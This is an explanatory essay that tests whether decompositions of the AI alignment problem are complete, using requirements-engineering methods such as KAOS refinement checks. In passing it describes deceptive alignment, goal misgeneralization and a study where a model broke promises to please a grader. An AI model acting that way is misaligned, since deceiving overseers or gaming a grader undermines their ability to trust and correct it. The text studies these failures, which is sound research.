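# Checking whether decompositions of the AI alignment problem are complete

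## What does it mean to split up the alignment problem, and why does completeness matter?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what people want and avoid what people would judge harmful. Researchers usually work on it in parts. Some try to specify the right training objective, others to make sure the trained system adopts that objective, and others to keep the system competent in unfamiliar conditions. People who propose such a split, or decomposition, often assume that solving every part would solve the whole problem. This is a logical claim, and it can be false even if every part is worth working on. Requirements engineering, the discipline of determining what a system must do, has tests for such claims, but alignment researchers have rarely used them.

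### What training settles and what it leaves open

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers choose an objective, a rule that scores the model's outputs, and run an automated procedure that changes the parameters in small steps to improve the score. The score may be a loss, where lower is better (such as how badly the model predicted the next word of a text), or a reward, where higher is better (such as whether a program the model wrote passed its tests). Alignment researchers call this scoring rule the base objective.

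Let D be the distribution that training examples come from, and let R(x, f(x)) be the reward a model f earns for its response to an input x. Training raises the average of R(x, f(x)) over D. This average is the training score, and it doesn't depend on what f does with inputs that D never produces. Two models that respond the same way to every input from D therefore get the same score, even if they respond differently to other inputs. A change between the inputs in training and the inputs in use is called a distribution shift, and nearly every system in real use encounters one.

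Models that score alike on one test can differ widely on other inputs, and how widely has to be measured. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 instances of the language model BERT on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the usual test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They were then tested on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, and scores on the usual test were almost no help in predicting which models would do well.

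Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) produced a similar effect on purpose in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They taught a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions under two names, each about half the time. As "Alice" it answered correctly when the label A preceded the question and refused when the label was B; as "Bob" it did the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning (training on reward) with only A-labeled questions. Accuracy on those questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, but accuracy on the same questions with label B fell from 0.40 to zero.

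Barzdukas and colleagues treat the model as a mixture of fixed policies (ways of responding), where policy i has weight w<sub>i</sub> and earns average reward r<sub>i</sub> on the training distribution. If training adjusts only the weights, the weight of every policy whose r<sub>i</sub> is below the maximum goes to zero. Behavior outside the training distribution does not affect r<sub>i</sub>, so the surviving policy can be excellent or useless there. The researchers built this case themselves and do not expect natural failures to look much like it, but it shows that the training score can rise while performance collapses elsewhere, even when the model has the ability to do well in both places.

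### How a model might come to have a goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how training might produce a model that competently pursues the wrong goal, which would be worse than a model that refuses half its questions. The paper calls a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap, for example, isn't an optimizer even though it keeps water in the bottle, because its designer did the searching.

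The training procedure is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches through possible settings of the parameters. If the model it finds also runs a search, that model is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is used here as the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion that guides its search is its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to yield good scores in training, not one that a programmer wrote.

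Why would training turn up such a thing? One of the paper's arguments turns on variety. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy, and training has a total amount P of optimization to spend. It can spend c(x) of this on a model able to do an amount x of searching for itself whenever it acts, and spread what remains over the N situations. Each situation then gets

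(P − c(x))/N + x.

The first term shrinks as N grows, but x does not, so varied environments favor models that search. Hubinger and colleagues present this as a toy model with many questionable simplifications, and they expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

Their example of a mismatch is an agent in a maze that earns reward for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may skillfully head for the red objects.

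Something close to this has since happened in a trained agent. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is for reaching a coin, and always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The agent kept its skills in the new levels but not its apparent goal. The experiment does not show whether the agent was running an internal search, so we don't know if it was a mesa-optimizer in the strict sense.

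In later work, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activity of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and has no built-in planner. They could predict from this activity which way the agent would later push each box, and they could change what it did by altering the activity. The agent's method resembled a search running forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. This is good evidence that training can produce search, but the agent used its plans to solve the puzzle, so it is not an example of a mismatched goal.

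The evidence from language models is less clear. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found a sparse set of components in a coding model that encode the next step of a task before the model begins to write it. Transplanting the encoding into a program in another language usually made the model carry out the same step there. But the steps came from the prompt, and the model seems to reread them as it works, so they differ from a goal instilled by training.

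*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of a more lasting tendency. It starts from an ambiguity like that of the red doors. As long as the grader, the automated process that scores outputs, rewards what the developers intend, a model that follows the grader behaves identically to one that follows the developers' intention. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained copies of a model on invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing tasks no matter what, and the other implied that it rewards honesty. Each copy then faced a coding task where it had to choose between finishing and keeping a promise.

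A late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time under the first belief and 9% under the second. An earlier version from the same run broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Højmark and colleagues measured how far behavior depends on a belief about the grader, which again falls short of finding a mesa-objective but raises much the same practical worry for a developer.

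### Outer and inner alignment

The 2019 paper also introduced the best-known split of the alignment problem. It distinguishes what the programmers intend, the base objective they wrote down, and the mesa-objective of the model that training produced. Outer alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the programmers' intentions and the base objective, and inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. The names reflect where the gaps lie, since the inner gap is entirely within the machine-learning system and the outer gap is between that system and people.

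A company that rewards a model for making as many paperclips as possible has an outer problem, because nobody would want the result if the model pursued that objective perfectly. The agent that chases red objects has an inner problem, because it learned a different objective even though its reward was fine. Jan Leike and colleagues had earlier described the "reward-result gap", the difference between the reward used in training and the objective that an observer would infer from the system's behavior. Hubinger and colleagues refined this idea by singling out one cause of the gap.

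The terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" caught on, but their meanings have drifted. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) uses them in roughly the original sense. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) applies them by analogy to two stages of a classifier's prediction, estimating how likely each class is and then turning those estimates into a choice that accounts for how bad each kind of error is. A claim that outer plus inner alignment is enough therefore means little until both terms are defined.

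### From a diagram to a claim that can fail

In 2020 Evan Hubinger drew a diagram that placed outer and inner alignment among several other subproblems. The top-level aim was that a system take no action people would judge bad or dangerous. Hubinger specified that the arrows were implications, so solving all the direct subproblems of a problem solves that problem, though the reverse doesn't necessarily hold. In 2021 Abram Demski redrew the scheme as an and-or graph, in which an arc joins subgoals that are together sufficient for the goal above them, and separate arcs mark alternative routes to the same goal. Demski's version has two routes, one through the model's goal and one through how well its training behavior carries over to new situations.

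Requirements engineers draw the same kind of graph. Van Lamsweerde's *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* surveys an approach that starts from what a system should achieve, stated at several levels of abstraction. Its practitioners check whether achieving the lower-level goals is enough to achieve the higher ones. The same check applies to any arrow that stands for an implication. One conceivable situation in which every subgoal holds but the goal fails refutes the implication.

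Very little work connects the two fields. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) proposed treating the safety of superintelligent AI as a requirements problem, but noted that existing theory did not cover systems that create new goals for themselves while running. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) applies goal refinement, which splits goals into subgoals step by step, to machine-learning systems.

If the implications don't hold, every subproblem can be solved and the system can still be unsafe. In an invented example, an AI system sets drug doses in a hospital. One team designs a reward that captures exactly what doctors and patients want, and a second team shows that the trained model has learned exactly that goal. Then the hospital buys new equipment that reports measurements in a different unit, the model misreads them, and a patient gets ten times the right dose. The model had the right goal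 but was incompetent in a situation it had not met before. Hubinger's diagram has a separate subproblem for this, robust capability, and Hubinger said that outer and inner alignment do not add up to safe behavior without it. Both teams did their jobs, so someone using only the two-part split would have had no warning from their results.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, intends to break alignment into a mapped set of problems and then direct money and people to them. AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* lists three problems that alignment methods must address together: rewarding good behavior that humans cannot efficiently judge, keeping leftover errors from lining up in harmful ways, and getting AI systems to perform as well as they can when they help to supervise. If a map like this leaves out a problem, grants based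 on the map will not fund work on it.

Some papers state the conditions their arguments depend on, which lets readers challenge an argument at a specific point. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines an argument that one slightly superhuman system would be safe in limited internal use. The argument rests on four key claims, and the paper also names assumptions that still need work, such as a guarantee that models do not avoid trying out strategies that training would then reinforce. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, likewise state which problems their reduction leaves unsolved.

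### Enough, needed, or merely handy

People who defend a decomposition may be making any of three claims. They may mean that the parts are sufficient, so solving all of them solves the whole problem, that each part is necessary, so the problem can't be solved without it, or only that the parts are a sensible way to divide the work. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others.

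The 2019 paper claimed that if developers cannot reliably prevent mesa-optimizers, they will need some solution to both the outer and the inner problem. It did not claim that solving both would be enough for safety. The 2020 diagram shows conditions that are sufficient, and its author explicitly declined to claim that they are also necessary. For instance, a model with no internal search has no mesa-objective to align, but it might still behave well. AISI's "must" is also a claim of necessity, so it does not imply that the three problems are a full list. *Misaligned by Design* calls aligned objectives almost certainly necessary and treats whether they are sufficient as a separate question.

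Whether a split is useful is independent of whether its parts are jointly sufficient and individually necessary. For example, "the system behaves well on weekdays" and "the system behaves well at weekends" are jointly sufficient for alignment and each is necessary, but the split is worthless because both parts need all the same research. One reader of Demski's graph proposed a better standard, that each subproblem should involve only one or a few components of the system, such as the training objective or the model's architecture, so that separate groups can work without undoing each other's results.

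A split can also help without meeting that standard. Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, arrived at logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. He got there by looking first for systems with one desirable property at a time, then for systems with several. The finished method has no parts that correspond to those properties, but the list still guided the research well, and nobody had to show that it was complete.

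## How do requirements engineers check that subgoals add up to a goal?

A team designing an ambulance dispatch system needs more than a helpful list like Garrabrant's. If the jobs it assigns don't add up to help arriving in time, a patient may die even though everyone did their job. Axel van Lamsweerde and colleagues at the Université catholique de Louvain developed a method for such work called KAOS ("Keep All Objectives Satisfied").

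### Goals, agents and domain properties

In KAOS, a goal is a statement of what a system should achieve, maintain or avoid, such as "train doors stay closed while the train is moving". The system includes both the software and its surroundings. Its active components, called agents, may be programs, devices or people. A domain property describes the world without prescribing anything, such as "a train is moving exactly when its speed is not zero". Engineers can negotiate or weaken a goal but not a domain property, as van Lamsweerde explains in *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*.

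An AND-refinement splits a goal into subgoals that should together achieve it. An OR-refinement offers a choice between several such sets. In lecture slides from 2003, van Lamsweerde warns against confusing this choice with a split into cases. Supplying library books on paper or electronically is an OR-refinement, because the two options describe different systems. The subgoals "readers borrow a copy when one is available" and "a copy comes back soon when none is available" cover two cases that the same library has to handle, so they belong to an AND-refinement. Demski's two routes to alignment form an OR-refinement, so a gap in one route does not affect the other.

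Engineers keep refining subgoals until a single agent can take responsibility for each one. A subgoal assigned to the new software is called a requirement, and one assigned to a person or an existing device is called an expectation. For example, passengers are expected to leave the train when the doors open at their destination. The software can't enforce expectations, but the goal may still depend on them.

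### The relation between machine and world

"Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", a 1997 paper by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, sets out what an argument has to establish to get from software to a goal. Zave has since summarized its position as being that for requirements the environment "is the only thing". People want something to happen in the world, but a programmer can only write rules about what the machine senses and controls, so something has to connect those rules to the result people want.

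In words, the relation is as follows. Suppose the machine meets its specification, the assumptions about people and devices hold, the domain properties are true, and none of these statements contradict each other. Then the requirements must hold in the world. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, writes this as

{SPEC, ASM, DOM} ⊨ Req.

The symbol ⊨ means "entails", so the statement on its right is true in every possible situation where everything on its left is true. In *A reference model for requirements engineering*, Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) teach the relation to students as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula".

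Van Lamsweerde illustrates this with a car that releases its own handbrake. The requirement is that the brake releases when the engine revs up. The specification is that the software sets a control signal to "off" when an engine reading is "up". Two assumptions connect them. The first is that the reading is "up" exactly when the engine revs up, and the second is that the signal is "off" exactly when the brake is released. Together, these imply that when the engine revs up, the reading is "up", so the software sets the signal to "off" and the brake releases. Without the second assumption, a car with a jammed brake could meet the specification and still fail the requirement. The earlier invented hospital example was missing an assumption of this kind, that measurements would always arrive in the same unit.

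### Three conditions for a correct refinement

KAOS applies the same reasoning to every refinement of a goal into subgoals. Let G be the goal, SG<sub>1</sub>, …, SG<sub>n</sub> the subgoals and Dom the known domain properties. Van Lamsweerde calls the refinement correct if it meets three conditions.

- Completeness: {SG<sub>1</sub>, …, SG<sub>n</sub>, Dom} ⊨ G. If all the subgoals hold and the domain properties are true, the goal must hold.
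- Consistency: {SG<sub>1</sub>, …, SG<sub>n</sub>, Dom} ⊭ false. At least one possible situation makes all the subgoals and domain properties true together.
- Minimality: for each i, {all the subgoals except SG<sub>i</sub>, Dom} ⊭ G. If any one subgoal goes, the rest no longer guarantee the goal.

An incomplete refinement leads to missing requirements, and a non-minimal one makes people build things that the goal does not need.

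### The 14-minute ambulance

Several KAOS papers use ambulance dispatch as their example. The top goal is that an ambulance reaches the scene within 14 minutes of the report (the real standard demands this in 95% of cases). Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, in *A Probabilistic Framework for Goal-Oriented Risk Analysis*, write it as

IncidentReported ⇒ ◊<sub>≤14 min</sub> AmbulanceOnScene.

Here ⇒ means that the rule applies at every moment, and ◊<sub>≤14 min</sub> means "at some point in the next 14 minutes". They first split the goal into one minute for allocating an ambulance and 13 minutes for getting it to the scene, and then divide the 13 minutes into two stages:

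IncidentReported ⇒ ◊<sub>≤1 min</sub> AmbulanceAllocated

AmbulanceAllocated ⇒ ◊<sub>≤2 min</sub> AmbulanceMobilized

AmbulanceMobilized ⇒ ◊<sub>≤11 min</sub> AmbulanceOnScene.

Adding up the subgoals' time limits proves that the refinement is complete. If a report arrives at time t, the control room allocates an ambulance by t + 1, the crew mobilizes by t + 3, and the ambulance arrives by t + 14. The refinement is also minimal. Without the second subgoal, for example, the control room could allocate an ambulance whose crew never gets the order.

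If the service gives crews four minutes to mobilize instead of two and changes nothing else, the limits add up to 16 minutes and the following history becomes possible.

| Event | Limit after the previous event | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reported | – | 09:00 |
| Ambulance allocated | 1 minute | 09:01 |
| Ambulance mobilized | 4 minutes | 09:05 |
| Ambulance on scene | 11 minutes | 09:16 |

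Every subgoal holds, but the ambulance is two minutes late. This history is a countermodel, so the refinement is incomplete. The drive might take only six minutes on most days, so the service could run for months without a late arrival. That record would show that the subgoals and the goal can hold together, but not that the subgoals guarantee the goal. Similarly, a long run of good behavior from a trained model does not show that a set of alignment subgoals guarantees alignment.

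The service could repair the refinement by cutting the driving limit to nine minutes. But whether the same subgoals pass the check also depends on what the engineers assume about the world. If the district is so small that a mobilized ambulance always reaches the scene within nine minutes, the engineers can add this fact to the domain properties, and the refinement is complete again, since 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. The 11-minute driving subgoal is then redundant, so the refinement is no longer minimal.

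However, anyone can make an incomplete refinement complete by adding the domain property "whenever these subgoals hold, the goal holds". The logic allows this, so the dispute is about whether the added property is true. Most arguments over whether a decomposition of alignment is complete are about statements like this, and critics can't examine them until somebody writes them down.

A minimal refinement can include subgoals that are stricter than necessary. If the ambulance service required mobilization within one minute, the refinement would still be minimal, even though a longer limit would be enough. The subgoals also need not be necessary conditions of the goal. Removing one removes the guarantee that the goal will be met, but the goal may still be met in another way. For example, an ambulance that happens to be passing may stop at an accident before anyone has allocated it.

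### Why contradictory subgoals pass the completeness test

A set of subgoals is complete if the goal is true in every possible situation where all the subgoals and domain properties are true. If the subgoals and domain properties can't all be true together, this condition holds for any goal.

Suppose the service goes back to the original limits but adds a safety rule that no ambulance may mobilize until five minutes after its allocation, so that the crew can check the equipment. Suppose also that, by the domain properties, somebody eventually reports an incident. The control room must then allocate an ambulance, and the crew must mobilize within two minutes but also wait at least five. No history satisfies all these conditions, so together they entail both that an ambulance arrives within 14 minutes and that no ambulance ever arrives. An engineer who tested only for completeness would approve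 this plan, although nobody could carry it out.

The consistency condition catches the mistake only because the domain properties include a report. Without one, a history in which nothing happens satisfies every subgoal, because each applies only after a report or an allocation. The contradictory set would then pass the consistency test. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, in *Handling Knowledge Uncertainty in Risk-Based Requirements Engineering*, exclude such trivial cases by counting a goal as satisfied only where the condition that triggers it occurs. Tests of AI safety subgoals need the same precaution, because otherwise a set of subgoals could pass even if only a system that is never switched on can meet them all.

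### How engineers run the checks

The ambulance limits are easy to check by hand, but a real goal model may contain many refinements. Van Lamsweerde and Letier note in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* that each refinement needs a proof once it is formalized. Van Lamsweerde's *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security* describes three ways to do these proofs.

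The most direct method is to give the formulas to a theorem prover, a program that constructs or checks logical proofs. Van Lamsweerde considered this heavyweight because an expert had to guide the program. A failed proof attempt also gave little indication of what was wrong with the refinement.

An easier method is to prove common refinement patterns once and reuse them, as Darimont and van Lamsweerde (1996) describe in *Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration*. An engineer who matches a refinement to a pattern doesn't need to write a new proof. Three patterns come up often.

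The milestone pattern inserts an intermediate condition M between C and T. If C leads to M and M leads to T, then C leads to T. The ambulance example uses the pattern twice, first with allocation as the milestone and then with mobilization.

The case pattern divides the circumstances in which the goal applies. The ambulance papers split "an allocated ambulance mobilizes" into one subgoal for ambulances on the road and another for those at their station. These subgoals add up to the goal only if every allocated ambulance is in one of those two places. If the control room can also allocate an ambulance parked at a hospital, neither subgoal covers it, and it may never mobilize.

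The guard pattern is for goals that have to wait for permission. (Some of van Lamsweerde's earlier papers call it a case pattern.) Suppose that a train on one block of track should eventually reach the next block, and that a signal guards the way. Two subgoals come to mind at once: the signal eventually turns to "go", and a train that is on its block while the signal is at "go" eventually moves to the next block. Van Lamsweerde shows that the pattern contains a third subgoal, which is easy to miss: the train must stay on its block until it moves to the next one. In symbols, the three are

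C ⇒ ◊ D

C ∧ D ⇒ ◊ T

C ⇒ C W T,

where C means that the train is on its block, D that the signal is at "go", T that the train is on the next block, and C W T that C stays true unless T comes about.

The formal proof takes 11 lines. In outline, the third subgoal means that the train either stays where it is until it reaches the next block or stays there forever. In the first case, the goal holds. In the second, the train is still there when the signal turns to "go", and the second subgoal means that it then moves to the next block. Without the third subgoal, the signal might turn to "go" when the train is no longer there.

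The third method looks for a countermodel directly. A refinement is incomplete exactly when some situation satisfies

SG<sub>1</sub> ∧ … ∧ SG<sub>n</sub> ∧ Dom ∧ ¬G,

that is, when the subgoals and domain properties can all be true and the goal false. A SAT solver is a program that searches for a way to make such a formula true. The engineer first chooses particular objects, such as one train and a few blocks, and sets a maximum length for the histories. Software translates the problem for the solver and turns any solution back into a readable story. When van Lamsweerde gave a tool called FAUST the train refinement with only its first two subgoals, it produced a history in which the train goes back to the previous block. The story is odd, but it points straight at the missing subgoal.

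Finding a countermodel proves that the subgoals are incomplete, but failing to find one may not prove that they are complete, because the search covers only a limited set of objects and histories. A solver restricted to ten-minute histories could not show that the altered ambulance plan is incomplete, since no ambulance can be late before the fourteenth minute. Patterns give a full proof of completeness, but only for refinements that fit them.

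All three methods need statements precise enough to be true or false of a given history, and most alignment subgoals are not yet stated that precisely. The search for countermodels by hand is the easiest to apply to alignment. An analyst fixes one definition of each subgoal, then tries to describe a system that meets all the subgoals and still does harm.

### Subgoals that an agent can carry out

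A refinement can meet all three conditions without making any progress toward achieving the goal. Suppose someone refines the ambulance goal into a single subgoal that just restates it, that an ambulance arrives within 14 minutes. The subgoal entails the goal because the two are identical. It is also consistent, and the refinement is minimal because nothing guarantees an arrival without that subgoal.

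KAOS deals with this by requiring each final subgoal to be realizable, meaning within the power of the one agent responsible for it. *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration* (Letier and van Lamsweerde, 2002) defines this exactly. Each agent monitors some variables and controls others. A goal is realizable by an agent if some rule for setting the controlled variables, based only on what the agent has observed so far, produces exactly the histories that the goal allows.

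They illustrate this with a pump that keeps water out of a mine. Its controller reads a high-water signal and operates a switch, so it can realize "when the signal is on, the switch is on". It cannot realize "when the water is high, the motor runs", because it doesn't directly observe the water or control the motor. Other agents have to make the signal match the water level and the motor respond to the switch.

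A controller could guarantee the goal "when the water is high, the switch is on" by never turning the switch off. Letier and van Lamsweerde's definition rules this out because it requires the controller's possible histories to be exactly those the goal allows, and the goal also allows the switch to be off when the water is low. An AI model that refuses all requests because it can't recognize dangerous ones fails the test for the same reason.

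They also prove that a goal is unrealizable by an agent if and only if at least one of five things is true:

- The goal depends on something the agent can't monitor.
- It constrains something the agent can't control.
- It makes the agent's present action depend on future events.
- Outside circumstances can make it impossible to achieve.
- It has no deadline, so the agent could put it off forever without ever having clearly failed.

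The dispatch software runs into three of these. Its proposed goal is to mobilize, within three minutes, a free ambulance that can reach the incident within 11 minutes. But the software can't observe where the incident is or which ambulances are free, it can't make a crew set off, and at times no free ambulance is near enough. Letier and van Lamsweerde therefore divide the work. A control-room assistant fills in an accurate incident form, and other agents keep the information on ambulances accurate. The software uses these records to allocate an ambulance, and the crew mobilizes it. A further subgoal is that a free ambulance is always within 11 minutes of every location. The software can now achieve its own subgoal, and the other requirements are stated explicitly.

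Alignment subgoals can fail this test even when they would complete a refinement. The people training a model control its data and reward, but they cannot yet reliably determine its mesa-objective, if it has one. A training team therefore cannot directly realize the subgoal "The mesa-objective agrees with the base objective." The team must refine it further into things they can measure and change, and check each new refinement for completeness.

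### Completeness is not adequacy

A refinement can be correct and still lead to disaster if its domain properties, the statements about the world that it relies on, are false. The car with the automatic handbrake should release the brake when, and only when, the driver wants to start. The argument for its design assumes that the engine revs up only when the driver presses the accelerator. But van Lamsweerde points out that the engine also revs up when the air conditioning comes on, so on a hot day the brake may release while the driver wants to stay stopped. He makes the same point about an aircraft landing on a wet runway in Warsaw.

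The top goal can also be wrong. Requirements engineers call a goal adequate if it captures what people want, and van Lamsweerde lists adequacy separately from completeness and consistency. A proof that the subgoals entail the goal can't show that the goal is adequate, because the proof takes the goal as given.

The ambulance formula is inadequate in at least two ways. It would be true even if the ambulance arrived with no medical equipment. It also doesn't specify which incident the ambulance attends. If two people report separate accidents and one ambulance reaches the first within ten minutes, the formula is true for both reports, even though nobody has come to the second. Van Lamsweerde and Letier avoid the second problem in their more detailed formula for mobilization by naming the incident each ambulance is sent to.

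Engineers test adequacy by asking people why they want a goal, which may uncover a more basic one, and by working through concrete scenarios with them to see whether the goal gives the right result. Van Lamsweerde's survey describes both techniques. These techniques can expose mistakes but can't prove that none remain.

Adequacy concerns the goal at the top of Hubinger's diagram, that the system takes no action people would judge bad or dangerous. Outer alignment is one of the subgoals below it, though the two are easy to confuse because both concern what people want. A system that does nothing might satisfy the top goal, but hardly anyone would regard it as a solution to the alignment problem.

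## Which decompositions of alignment are in use, and what does each claim?

Testing a decomposition for completeness requires a goal, a set of subgoals, and a claim that the subgoals guarantee the goal. Many published decompositions of alignment lack the claim. Some list ways that AI could cause harm, and others list properties that a good system should have. Every item on such a list may be correct even if the list includes no claim that the items are enough. Hubinger's 2020 diagram is a goal tree that does include this claim, and much of the later argument over terms refers back to it.

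### Hubinger's goal tree

Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) gives the definitions behind the diagram. Several depend on the behavioral objective, the goal an agent appears to pursue. Formally, this is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward function from observed behavior) would recover. The definitions also refer to the optimal policy for an objective, which is what an agent with that objective would do if it never made a mistake.

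- Impact alignment: the agent takes no action that people would judge bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic.
- Intent alignment: the optimal policy for the agent's behavioral objective is impact aligned with people.
- Outer alignment: every model that performs optimally on the objective, given perfect training and infinite data, is intent aligned.
- Inner alignment: the optimal policy for a mesa-optimizer's mesa-objective is impact aligned with the base objective.
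- Objective robustness: the optimal policy for the agent's behavioral objective is impact aligned with the base objective.
- Capability robustness: the agent performs well on its behavioral objective, even outside the training distribution.
- Robustness: the agent performs well on the base objective, even outside the training distribution.

Outer alignment is a property of an objective, whereas the others are properties of a trained agent. "Perfect training and infinite data" means that the model gives the best possible output for every input it ever receives, including after deployment. An objective that rewards the right behavior only on training inputs is therefore not outer aligned in Hubinger's sense.

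The definitions refer to optimal policies because a goal can be harmless when a weak agent pursues it. One reader of the post gave the example of a robot that tries to beat a person at chess. A weak robot looks for good moves, but a stronger one might find that it can drug its opponent's tea. Since the optimal policy for "win at chess" may include drugging the tea, the weak robot isn't intent aligned either, although it has done nothing wrong.

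Hubinger draws three implications from these definitions:

inner alignment → objective robustness

outer alignment ∧ objective robustness → intent alignment

intent alignment ∧ capability robustness → impact alignment.

Hubinger supports the first by arguing that a mesa-optimizer's behavior should reveal the goal it is searching for. Its behavioral objective should then match its mesa-objective, and so should be aligned with the base objective if the mesa-objective is. For the second, outer alignment ensures that the base objective measures what people care about, and objective robustness keeps the behavioral objective aligned with the base objective. The third adds competence, since a system that pursues a good goal effectively, even in unfamiliar conditions, will do good things.

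Written as a goal tree, with each goal above its subgoals, the scheme looks like this:

- Impact alignment
  - Intent alignment
    - Outer alignment
    - Objective robustness
      - Inner alignment
  - Capability robustness

The two pairs of subgoals are AND-refinements. Inner alignment is the only subgoal under objective robustness because Hubinger regards it as one way to achieve that robustness, available only if the model is a mesa-optimizer.

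Hubinger also used the tree to classify deceptive alignment as an inner alignment problem. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own goal later. If a model could deceive people without being a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger would call that an objective robustness problem instead.

A second diagram in the same post groups the subgoals differently. It drops intent alignment and puts robustness in the middle:

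objective robustness ∧ capability robustness → robustness

outer alignment ∧ robustness → impact alignment.

Hubinger presented the two diagrams as equivalent. Every term keeps its definition, and both trees rest on outer alignment, objective robustness and capability robustness.

### Demski's two routes

Demski's first and-or graph, from 2021, merges these diagrams. One arc marks intent alignment and capability robustness as jointly sufficient for impact alignment, and another does the same for outer alignment and robustness. In this version, people who prefer different routes disagree only about which subgoals belong together.

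Demski thought the disagreement went deeper, because the two camps use some of the words differently. *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* (Demski, 2021) suggests defining intent alignment by the mesa-objective, the goal inside the model, instead of the behavioral objective, the goal its behavior displays. Demski considered this closer to what Paul Christiano, who popularized the idea of intent alignment, meant by it. Under this definition, capability robustness no longer supplies exactly what intent alignment leaves out, because it concerns how well a model pursues its behavioral objective. On this route through the tree, Demski replaced it with "inner robustness", meaning that the model pursues its mesa-objective efficiently in a wide range of circumstances.

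A revised graph followed, with a separate set of subgoals for each route.

| | Objective-focused route | Generalization-focused route |
|---|---|---|
| Outer part | Outer alignment: the base objective is aligned with people | On-distribution alignment: the base objective and the model's behavior are aligned with people on the training distribution |
| Inner part | Inner alignment: the model has a mesa-objective, and it is aligned with the base objective | Objective robustness: the behavioral objective is aligned with the base objective, even under distribution shift |
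| Capability part | Inner robustness: the model pursues its mesa-objective efficiently in many circumstances | Capability robustness: the model performs well on its behavioral objective, even off-distribution |
| Grouping | (outer + inner) + capability | outer + (inner + capability) |

On the objective-focused route, outer and inner alignment together are enough for intent alignment. Demski argues that alignment is transitive: if a base objective is aligned with people, so is any mesa-objective that is aligned with that base objective. Intent alignment and inner robustness together are then enough for impact alignment, which Demski calls "behavioral alignment".

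The generalization-focused route first combines objective robustness with capability robustness to get robustness, meaning good performance on the base objective in a wide range of circumstances. It then adds on-distribution alignment to get behavioral alignment, because a model that does well in training and generalizes well should do well everywhere.

Demski deliberately left "aligned" vague in these definitions, but warned against reading it as "equal". For example, a person who wants to drink coffee does not want a robot that also wants to drink coffee.

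Every subgoal on the objective-focused route requires the model to have a mesa-objective, while the generalization-focused route works whether or not it has one. Demski pointed out that this requirement doesn't match the aims of some researchers who work on "solving inner alignment", since they may hope to build systems with no inner optimizer at all.

Double-headed arrows join the two entries in each of the first three rows of the table. Demski calls these links pseudo-equivalences because they hold only loosely or with extra assumptions. For example, outer alignment trivially implies on-distribution alignment, but the reverse is false. Demski paired them anyway because, at least in current machine learning, the base objective affects the model only through the scores it gives in training. The other two links require the model to have a mesa-objective.

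Parts of different routes cannot always be combined safely. When a reader asked why no arc joined intent alignment to robustness, Demski answered that a model might have a mesa-objective that is good for people but be very bad at achieving it and very good at achieving something else.

After publishing the graph, Demski changed its definition of objective robustness. The original definition refers to the base objective outside the training distribution, but training gives the model no direct information about what that objective would reward there. Demski therefore proposed that objective robustness should mean only that the behavioral objective "generalizes acceptably". Demski left open what counts as acceptable, but required that people be happy with a model that has high average performance in training and behaves acceptably elsewhere. Preferably, acceptable generalization should also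 be easier to achieve than exactly correct generalization.

With this revision, the generalization-focused route would guarantee only that the system does nothing terrible, whereas the objective-focused route would produce a system that robustly pursues aligned goals. Demski noted that the top goal could therefore be split into a stronger and a weaker version. Anyone comparing the routes has to decide which version they want, because choosing between them makes sense only if both are supposed to achieve the same goal.

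### Christiano's separation of motive from ability

"Intent alignment" is narrower than either definition above. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Christiano calls an AI system aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition covers the system's motives but not its knowledge or ability.

If an assistant buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges, Christiano still counts the assistant as aligned, because it was trying to do what the operator wanted. Better knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. An aligned assistant might also misunderstand an instruction, overlook a harmful side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

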